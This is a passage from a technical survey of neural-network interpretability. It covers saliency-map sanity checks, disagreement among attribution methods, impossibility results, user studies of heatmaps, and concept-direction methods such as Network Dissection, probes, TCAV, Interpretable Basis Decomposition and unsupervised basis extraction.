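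Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, produced almost the same picture of the bird from the random network as from the trained one, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the bird's outline also stayed visible, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because the formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image stays visible whatever the gradients are.

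In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no neural network, produces very similar pictures. Someone who debugs a network with such a map sees the input image but learns almost nothing about the network. Researchers used the same kind of control in 2025 and 2026, when they applied dictionary methods to random networks.

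The defenders replied that the test is a poor way to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because one noisy map does not resemble another, so a method may pass because it is noisy. The paper also argues that a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either. In a different test, which covers parts of the image and checks whether the network's score falls most where the map is brightest, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain and integrated gradients. Lapuschkin, one of Binder's co-authors, had used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the source tags in the horse photographs.

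Other papers found that the results of sanity checks depend on the set-up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images and passed the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to random weights.

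These replies show that passing the test is weak evidence for a method. They are less useful for defending a method that fails it completely. Binder's argument about the lake applies only while the lower layers are intact, but guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture even when every layer was random.

### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one explanation method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

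Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures and applied them to six methods. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP scored whole segments of the image and agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

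The pattern of results suggests that some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the product of gradient and input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, while integrated gradients divides up the difference from a baseline. In the OR example above, the gradient is (0, 0) and integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), and both are correct for what they measure.

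Users, however, rarely chose a method by the question they wanted to answer. In 86% of responses to a separate online study by Krishna and colleagues, people either resolved disagreements between methods by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more. Users then have less need to choose between methods, but two methods can agree on a wrong answer. The approach is also no longer post-hoc, because it changes the model.

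### What attributions can't establish

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what a user can infer from an attribution about the model's output at nearby inputs. The user wants to know how the output changes when one input moves by at most δ from its current value. For example, they might ask whether an applicant's predicted chance of a loan would rise or fall if the applicant's income went up slightly. The user has to answer by applying some rule to the attributions alone.

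The main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear means here that if the model is simply a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The baseline includes values of the input that lie outside the range of ±δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with any function made of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

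Then, whatever rule the user applies,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability that it answers "falls" across all models whose output falls. Its specificity is the lowest probability that it answers "rises" across all models whose output rises. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and no rule can guarantee doing better than guessing.

Two models with a single input show why. The input's baseline is 0 and its present value is 1, so completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the present value and keeps rising. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 halfway, then falls to 1 at the present value and keeps falling. The input gets an attribution of 1 in both models, but raising it from its present value increases A's output and reduces B's. The user wants to know how the model behaves near the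 present value, but the attribution depends on how it behaves far away, near the baseline.

This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might never bend like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output would rise with a given input, and whether it was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the tests were about single pixels, while people who read heatmaps look at regions.

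The positive results are narrower. All these methods recover a linear model correctly, and the gradient detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and a user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when one input moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, n random trials succeed with probability at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% for five trials, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. Heatmaps can reduce that number by suggesting what to change.

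Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to establish when an attribution is safe to report. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares methods on tabular data and finds that none is best in all conditions, so it advises users to measure accuracy for their own case instead of choosing a method by reputation. For text, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) shows that methods can systematically favour certain words or positions, and that this bias varies with the method, the model and the random seed.

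*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes training several models that predict equally well and scoring each prediction by how far their attributions agree. The user reports an explanation if the score exceeds 0.7 and treats none as definitive if it is below 0.5. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, explains why agreement can fail. When two inputs are strongly correlated, equally accurate models may rely on either one, so no single ranking of the inputs can be complete, stable across the models and faithful to each. Both papers concern agreement among models. Knowing that other models would have given the same reasons does little to show a loan applicant how the lender's own model reached its decision.

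### Whether attributions help people

A faithful heatmap is useful only if people can learn from it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked 1,150 online participants to learn how an image classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps unrelated to the classifier, in case any picture at all made people pay more attention.

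There were three tasks. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, another distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart, and the third confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives accuracy relative to the group without heatmaps, so that 1 means no benefit:

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
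| Covering patches | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For huskies and wolves, the top three methods gave a statistically significant benefit. In the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, against 63% for people without maps. For leaves, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the plain gradient gave a significant benefit, and for foxes no method helped. The usual automatic test of faithfulness deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures the drop in the classifier's score. Results on this test did not predict which methods would help people, as the relationship was weak and, if anything, negative.

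Other experiments had similar results. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021), people classified photographs with a network's help. Heatmaps were no more useful than showing the most similar training images, and when classifying dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the network alone. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), participants guessed whether a network would answer a question about a picture correctly. Maps of the network's attention did not improve their guesses, because participants trusted the network whenever the map covered the relevant part of the picture.

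Colin and colleagues think heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. When a classifier uses snow to recognise wolves, a bright patch over the snow reveals the rule, but a bright patch over a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the ear's shape, its size or the colour of its fur. To check this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, and found that the heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar. Three tasks are too few to settle the matter, but the formula for Grad-CAM shows how the information is lost. The last convolutional layer of a VGG network describes each patch with 512 numbers, one per channel, and Grad-CAM adds them up into one. If the network distinguishes a pointed ear from a round one at that layer, the difference lies in the pattern of those 512 numbers, and reading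 it requires knowing what individual channels, or combinations of them, represent.

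## From neurons to labelled concept directions, 2013 to 2018

The usual way to find out what a neuron represents is to run a large set of images through the network, pick those that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. If they all show pointed ears, the researcher calls the neuron an ear detector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this procedure assumes the neurons' own axes are special. They tested the assumption and concluded it was wrong.

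### Are individual neurons special?

Let φ(x) be a layer's activation vector for the image x, and let eᵢ be the axis of neuron i, a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. A neuron's top images are the ones with the largest φ(x) · eᵢ. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, which mixes all the neurons in the layer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found the same pattern with photographs in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They took this as evidence that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole, not to individual neurons. But they judged only a handful of images for each direction, by eye, and acknowledged that this doesn't explain how a layer behaves on other inputs.

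Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a score instead. They merged several collections of labelled images into one called Broden, with over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues then measured how well each neuron outlines each concept. (A "neuron" here is one filter of a convolutional layer.) For neuron k and concept c, the procedure is:

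1. Find the threshold Tₖ that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
2. Enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of each image x, and mark the region Mₖ(x) where it exceeds Tₖ.
3. Compare that region with L꜀(x), the region labelled c, by computing the intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The numerator counts pixels in both regions, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one. The sums run over all images that have a label in the same category as c. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, the label covers 150 and 50 pixels are in both, the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25.

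Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector if its best IoU exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share only about 8% of their pixels. But the region marked for a neuron is small by design, so its IoU can't be high for a concept such as sky that fills much of a picture. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, raters found 194 of the 256 neurons interpretable. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those neurons, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

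Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 neurons in the scene network's last convolutional layer and scored the 256 new coordinates in the same way as the neurons. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. These results conflict with the view of Szegedy and colleagues, which implies that a random rotation should replace one set of interpretable directions with another of the same size.

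The rotation need not reduce the network's accuracy. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, tests this by retraining the upper layers of an AlexNet. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without rotation, and to 51.7% with a random rotation. Ten further rotations on each of two networks also reduced the number of detectors.

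Both findings can hold because Szegedy's concerns a few extreme images, while Bau's concerns every position above the threshold. Suppose a direction combines a "dog" neuron and a "wheel" neuron, each with a weight of 0.7. The dog neuron's activation goes up to 10, but the wheel neuron's only goes up to 8. The strongest images score 7 and all show dogs, while wheels appear only at scores of 5.6 or lower. Someone who looks at the top ten images sees a clean dog direction, but the IoU over the whole collection is low. In a real example from the longer paper, the top images for a mixed "head" direction look consistent, although its IoU is lower than that of the best single neuron.

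This experiment compared neurons only with random directions, so it doesn't establish that neurons are the best directions available. Their advantage also depends on how the network is trained. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, slightly improved accuracy but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily as the network learns. Training can also produce detectors for concepts that nobody labelled. For example, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports neurons that match trees both in a network that classifies scenes and in one that generates them. In 2026, researchers returned to the question of how far neurons are usable as they stand.

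Feature visualisation generates an image that activates a neuron, rather than searching for one among existing images. Researchers start from random pixels, compute how the neuron's activation changes with each pixel, adjust the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeat. The resulting images are sometimes hard to name. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reported that some neurons in the upper hidden layers of an image classifier each produced the same hybrid picture, such as a yellow dog merged with a bathtub, from any starting point. These neurons tended to respond to a variety of concepts.

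### Starting from the concept

Researchers who want to know about one particular concept can start from the concept and look for its direction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, did this with the classes that a network was trained to recognise. They left the network unchanged, took a layer's activation vector h for each image, and trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, to predict the class from it:

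class probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

The softmax function converts a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each row of the probe's weight matrix W is a direction in activation space. The training problem has no local optima that are worse than the global one. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers inserted at different depths.

In ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier of 1,000 kinds of object, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error dropped to 76% after the seventh of the network's 16 blocks, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The error falls because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use, even though a layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's bytes. The printout contains more information,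 but a person could recognise the lion in time to escape only from the photograph.

They also used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a network that was deliberately too deep, with 128 layers, and made it trainable by adding a connection that bypassed the first half. With the probes, they found that no useful signal was passing through the first half, although its weights were not zero.

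A learned direction can combine many neurons, which makes it possible to measure how much a single neuron misses. Before doing so, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, make a counting argument: a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must be spread over several filters. They then fitted weights wₖ for each Broden concept so that

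M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

exceeds ½ at the positions where the concept is present. Here Aₖ(x) is filter k's activation map, the bracket equals 1 where the activation exceeds the same 0.5% threshold as before and 0 elsewhere, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If only one weight is non-zero, this is essentially Bau's single-neuron detector, so the two are directly comparable.

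On images held out from fitting, combinations of filters outperformed the best single filter on average for every category of concept, and by up to four times for some colours. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, outlines of materials and parts were best with 8 filters, those of objects with 16 and those of colours with 128. Many filters also contributed to several concepts. Together with the rotation experiment, these results show that single neurons match human labels better than random directions do, but worse than directions fitted to those labels.

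### Concept activation vectors

A probe may detect stripes accurately from an image classifier's activations even if the classifier doesn't use stripes to recognise zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) added a step to measure whether it does. A user collects examples of a concept, sometimes as few as 30 pictures from a search engine, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier trained to separate the two sets by their activations in some layer gives a direction, as described earlier for "car". Scaled to length 1, this direction is the concept activation vector, v.

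Let f(x) be that layer's activation vector for the image x, and hₖ the part of the network that turns it into a score for class k. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the class score changes as the activation moves along v. The method's name, TCAV, stands for testing with concept activation vectors, and its score summarises a whole class:

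TCAV score = number of images of class k with S(x) > 0 / number of images of class k

If the sensitivity to stripes is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Kim and colleagues point out that the score uses only the sign of S(x). A concept that raises the network's zebra output by a tiny amount in every photograph therefore gets a score of 1.

Any two sets of pictures will produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with a fresh random set each time, and discard the concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. With so many runs, however, the test can detect very small differences. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 passes, so a concept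 can pass without mattering much. Passing also doesn't guarantee that the vector matches the word the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

The strongest evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which the right answer was approximately known. Kim and colleagues wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a set with a different proportion of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, while for cucumbers some relied more on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of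 the time, barely better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A medical example suggests how a specialist might use the scores. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts doctors use for diagnosis scored high. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 also scored high, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to reduce the weight the model gives those aneurysms at grade 1, but TCAV cannot do that.

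### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

TCAV tests one concept at a time and doesn't divide a prediction among several. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, set out to do so, and used "basis" in the loose sense for a set of labelled directions. They worked mainly on the last layer of image classifiers, which is often linear. If a is the activation vector just before that layer, the score for class k is

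hₖ(a) = wₖ · a + bₖ

so the class is itself a direction, wₖ. The aim is to write the direction for "living room" as a sum of directions for things like "sofa" and "table".

Zhou and colleagues first took 660 objects and parts from Broden, with about 30,000 images, and trained a logistic classifier for each concept. The classifier used the activation vector at one position to decide whether the concept was present there. They used 20 negative examples for each positive one and repeatedly added negatives that were hard to classify. The vector perpendicular to each classifier's boundary, rescaled to length 1, became the basis vector q for that concept. The classifiers' mean average precision, for which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.625 for AlexNet to 0.804 for ResNet-50.

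The second step is to find coefficients sᵢ and a residual r such that

wₖ = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

with r as short as possible. The coefficients must be positive, because people find it hard to make sense of a living room as partly "minus airport". To keep the list short, the program adds one concept at a time, always the one that reduces the residual most, and recalculates all the coefficients after each addition.

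Suppose, for example, that "living room" has the weight vector w = (3, 2, 2), and that the dictionary contains "sofa", q₁ = (1, 0, 0), and "table", q₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Alone, the best multiple of "sofa" leaves a residual of length 2.83, and the best multiple of "table", 3.4 × q₂, leaves one of 2.33. The program therefore picks "table" first. After it adds "sofa", the best fit is

(3, 2, 2) = 1.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2)

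The last vector is the residual, which no combination of the two concepts can reduce. To explain a prediction, we take the inner product of each term with the image's activation vector. With a bias of zero, two images might give:

| Activation | Score for "living room" | From "sofa" | From "table" | From the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 10 | 3 (30%) | 5 (50%) | 2 (20%) |
| (1, 0, 3) | 9 | 1.5 (17%) | 1.5 (17%) | 6 (67%) |

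The two scores are similar, but the concepts explain most of the first and only a third of the second. In many networks, a is an average over all positions in the image. Each term then gives a heatmap if we apply it to each position before averaging. These heatmaps, including the residual's, add up to the ordinary heatmap for the class. When the upper part of the network is not linear, Zhou and colleagues decompose Grad-CAM's averaged gradient in the same way, but they need a new decomposition for every image.

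For one photograph of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21% of the score, "palm" 7.6%, "tail" 6.6% and the residual 46%. Some explanations cast doubt on correct answers, as when VGG-16 recognised a pedestrian crossing partly through the direction for "airplane". Other explanations helped account for errors. When shown a recreation room where playing cards covered a table, ResNet-18 answered "art school", with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", while VGG-16 answered "cafeteria", with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map".

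On average, online raters found these explanations more reasonable than Grad-CAM heatmaps or explanations from single labelled neurons. When raters compared two networks that had given the same answer, the explanations helped them recognise ResNet-50 as better than shallower networks about as much as Grad-CAM did. The reasonableness ratings measure only how plausible the explanations seem.

The terms of the decomposition add up exactly to the score, which is why Zhou and colleagues call it faithful. But the terms of a decomposition into random vectors would too, because the residual makes up any difference. The size of the residual is more informative. It averaged 65.9% for scenes on ResNet-50, which Zhou and colleagues take to mean that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the 660 concepts they used.

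### Detecting a concept and using it

A probe can classify accurately even when the network has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio put probes into a network for handwritten digits with random weights, the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. Random layers can make data easier to separate, and the probe itself learns to classify it. A probe with enough inputs can also memorise its training examples. Early layers of Inception v3 produce millions of numbers per image, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe only 1,000 of them, chosen at random.

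The standard reply is to add controls, such as training the same probe on a network with random weights, or giving it a control task in which it must learn arbitrary labels unrelated to the concept. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the network. But even a probe that passes both controls may detect something that the network never uses. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations a₁ and a₂, and the class score is 2a₁. If "stripes" is present exactly when a₂ is positive, a probe will detect stripes perfectly, yet changing a₂ has no effect on the score.

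To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to intervene. They can shift the activation along a direction, or they can switch off single neurons and measure the loss of accuracy, as *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) did. TCAV computes the effect of a very small intervention without carrying it out, and it would correctly find a sensitivity of zero in the two-neuron example.

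But TCAV moves the activation along the probe's direction, which is a decoding direction and may differ from the one along which the concept enters. In the earlier example, "car" enters along (0.8, 0.6) and brightness along (1, 0), so the best probe for "car" points along (0, 1). If the score for some class is a₁ − a₂, adding one unit of car raises it by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, but moving one unit along the probe's direction lowers it by 1. The TCAV score would be 0 even though adding the concept always raises the class score. The significance test wouldn't detect the error, because every repetition would produce roughly the same probe. Interpretable Basis Decomposition avoids this error because the class vector wₖ, like the probes, is applied to the activation through an inner product.

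### Only the concepts on the list

All these methods require someone to choose the concepts in advance. Labelling images pixel by pixel takes a lot of work, and as Doumanoglou and colleagues note, each new field needs its own labels. Broden's labels for sofas and hedges don't help explain a network that reads X-rays. TCAV needs only a few dozen pictures of a concept, but the user must still think of the concept, and nobody would have thought to collect pictures of the source tags in the horse photographs.

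A missing concept can also distort the results for the others. If "sofa" had not been in the dictionary for the living room above, the coefficient of "table" would have been 3.4 instead of 2.5, and its contribution to the first image would have risen from 5 to 6.8 out of 10. The residual would have grown only from 2 to 3.2, so more than half of the sofa's contribution would have been attributed to "table". In a real network, nobody can detect this error from the percentages.

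Zhou and colleagues concede that even a very large dictionary might leave a residual, because a network may rely on visual features that match no human concept. They suggest that describing such features may require new methods. Unsupervised methods find the directions first and leave naming them until later.

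## Finding a basis without labels in vision networks, 2019 to 2025

To avoid choosing concepts in advance, researchers first had a program compile the list. Ghorbani and colleagues described such a program, ACE, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, ACE sorts patches from unlabelled images into groups with similar content. One can then treat each group as labelled and train a linear classifier to separate it from the other patches, which gives a direction as before. A person only has to look at the finished groups and name them. Such a program might have put the source tags from the horse photographs into their own group.

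However, the quality of each direction depends on the quality of its group. If the groups don't overlap, a patch showing a boat against the sky has to go into one group and counts as a negative example for the other. Most later methods look for directions in the activations themselves.

### Factorising the activations

A small example shows how much the directions depend on the method. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and "boat" adds (1, 0) to the activation while "sky" adds (0.6, 0.8). We record the activations for 100 patches of pure boat and 100 of pure sky. We then give a program these 200 activations, but not the labels or the two vectors.

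Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction along which the activations have the largest total squared projection, then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. In this example the first direction is (0.89, 0.45), exactly halfway between boat and sky, and every patch has the same coordinate along it. The second is (−0.45, 0.89), along which boat patches score −0.45 and sky patches 0.45. The first direction represents what the two concepts have in common and the second represents how they differ, so neither matches boat or sky.

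Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, refine the singular vectors by clustering. Clustering would solve the problem in the example, because the patches form two tight clusters whose centres are the two concepts. Graziani and colleagues also look for directions that affect the model's output, a step that Doumanoglou and colleagues describe as re-ranking the directions by gradients. Re-ranking may not fix a second weakness of SVD. A concept that appears in few patches adds little to the total that SVD maximises, so SVD may miss the concept even if it determines the prediction whenever it appears.

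Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) doesn't require right angles. If each row of a matrix A is the activation vector of one patch, NMF looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ C × S, with no negative entries in C or S

Each row of S is a direction, and each row of C gives the amounts of those directions in one patch. The non-negativity restriction suits activations after a ReLU, which are never negative. It also means that the program can only build a patch by adding parts together, so a boat is never represented as "sky minus something". Zhang and colleagues (2021) used NMF in a method called ICE, and Fel and colleagues (2023) used it in one called CRAFT.

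For the boat and sky patches, NMF can find the right answer, since (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) reproduce all 200 activations exactly. The neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also reproduce them exactly if every sky patch counts as 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second, so requiring that nothing be negative doesn't rule out either answer. Doumanoglou and colleagues add that NMF has no term for a constant offset shared by all activations. They also note that it has no simple decoding directions, so finding the amounts in a new patch requires solving a small optimisation problem instead of taking an inner product.

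ICE and the method of Graziani and colleagues also analyse the activations of one class at a time. This makes the results easy to connect with a prediction, but the methods may find a wheel separately for cars and for buses, and the results don't show whether the network uses the same direction for both.

All these methods give each concept a single direction. Vielhaben and colleagues (2022) instead let a concept occupy a subspace of several dimensions, which they find by sparse subspace clustering. In general, this technique describes each activation as a combination of as few others as possible. Those others tend to come from the same subspace, so the program can group activations by these links. Front and side views of a car, for example, might add different vectors to the activation, with other views in between. The amount of "car" is then the length of the activation's projection onto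 the subspace. If the coordinates along two perpendicular directions are 3 and 4, the length is 5, and a detector that used only one direction would measure only 3 or 4. The subspace has no preferred axes, so finding it doesn't show which directions inside it, if any, have a meaning of their own.

### Whether there is only one answer

Statisticians call a set of directions identifiable if the data and the assumptions rule out every other solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering or rescaling. In the example above, NMF's assumptions are too weak to do this. Leemann and colleagues study this problem for concept methods in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, including what principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) can recover. Both are classical methods, and the conditions under which they work are well known in statistics.

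PCA is SVD applied after subtracting the average activation. It recovers the concepts if their amounts are uncorrelated, the network encodes them at right angles, and some vary more than others. If they all vary equally, the activations spread equally in every direction, and PCA cannot distinguish the concepts' directions from any other perpendicular set.

ICA can often succeed where PCA fails, because it requires the coordinates to be independent, not just uncorrelated. Suppose two concepts each take the value +1 or −1, randomly and independently. The activations are then the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the corners have the coordinates (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, so PCA can't tell the two sets of axes apart. But they are no longer independent, because when one is nonzero, the other is always zero. ICA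 therefore chooses the original axes. Before looking for the rotation, ICA stretches the space until the activations vary equally in all directions, so the network doesn't have to encode the concepts at right angles.

This fails if the amounts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), because the cloud of activations is then round after the stretching, and its coordinates are independent in every rotation. ICA works only if at most one concept has normally distributed amounts.

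Independence is harder to satisfy in photographs. A patch of boat is usually not a patch of sky, and a patch containing a boat is more likely than most to contain water. Most named concepts depend on one another in this way, and neither PCA nor ICA is guaranteed to recover them when they do.

### A rotation that makes patches sparse

Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction, the 2023 method of Doumanoglou and colleagues, uses the fact that many concepts exclude each other, which is one kind of dependence. It therefore looks for the rotation that makes as many patches as possible sparse. The method has no proof of identifiability, so the evidence for it has to come from tests.

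Doumanoglou and colleagues justify the restriction to right angles separately for independent concepts and for concepts that exclude each other. If "car" and "red" are independent but the angle between their detectors is less than 90 degrees, some patches will register as red only because they register as car. For concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "tree", an angle above 90 degrees would be natural, but a large number of directions can't all be much more than 90 degrees apart. Three directions can all be 120 degrees apart, but in general the largest angle possible between every pair of n directions has the cosine −1/(n − 1), which for 512 directions gives 90.1 degrees. When Doumanoglou and colleagues pushed vectors apart numerically, they found them close to perpendicular once there were more than 64. Their argument doesn't cover concepts that occur together, such as "car"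 and "car door", and they say that the method can't handle these.

Each direction w has a threshold b and forms a detector, whose output for a patch with the activation x is

y = σ((w · x − b) / M)

The sigmoid function σ again keeps the output between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 means the detector finds its concept in the patch. M sets how gradually the output rises around the threshold. The program rescales the projections so that all detectors can share the same b and M during the search. It then adjusts b, M and the rotation to minimise a weighted sum of four penalties, or losses.

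The sparsity loss is an entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the detectors. The program divides each output by the sum of all outputs for that patch, q = y / Σy, and computes

sparsity loss = −Σ q log₂ q

Outputs of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) have an entropy of 0.57 bits, and three equal outputs have 1.58, the maximum for three detectors. But dividing by the sum removes the overall size of the outputs. Multiplying the first set by 0.35 leaves the entropy at 0.57, even though the largest output is now 0.315, too small for any detector to count as active. A search that minimised only entropy could therefore end with a basis in which no patch is assigned a concept.

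The maximum-activation loss prevents this by taking the logarithm of the original outputs:

maximum-activation loss = −Σ q log₂ y

| Detector outputs | Sparsity loss | Maximum-activation loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| (0.315, 0.0175, 0.0175) | 0.57 | 2.08 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 1.58 | 0.15 |

The last row shows that this loss wouldn't work alone either, since it is lowest when every detector fires.

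The two losses together still allow a useless solution in which one detector fires on every patch and the others never fire. The inactive-classifier loss therefore penalises any detector that fires on too few patches. In a typical setting with 512 detectors, each has to fire on at least 0.7/512 of all patches, or about 0.14%. The program raises each output to the power 2.5 before averaging, so an intermediate output of 0.5 counts as only 0.18, and a detector can't reach the minimum through low positive outputs on every patch.

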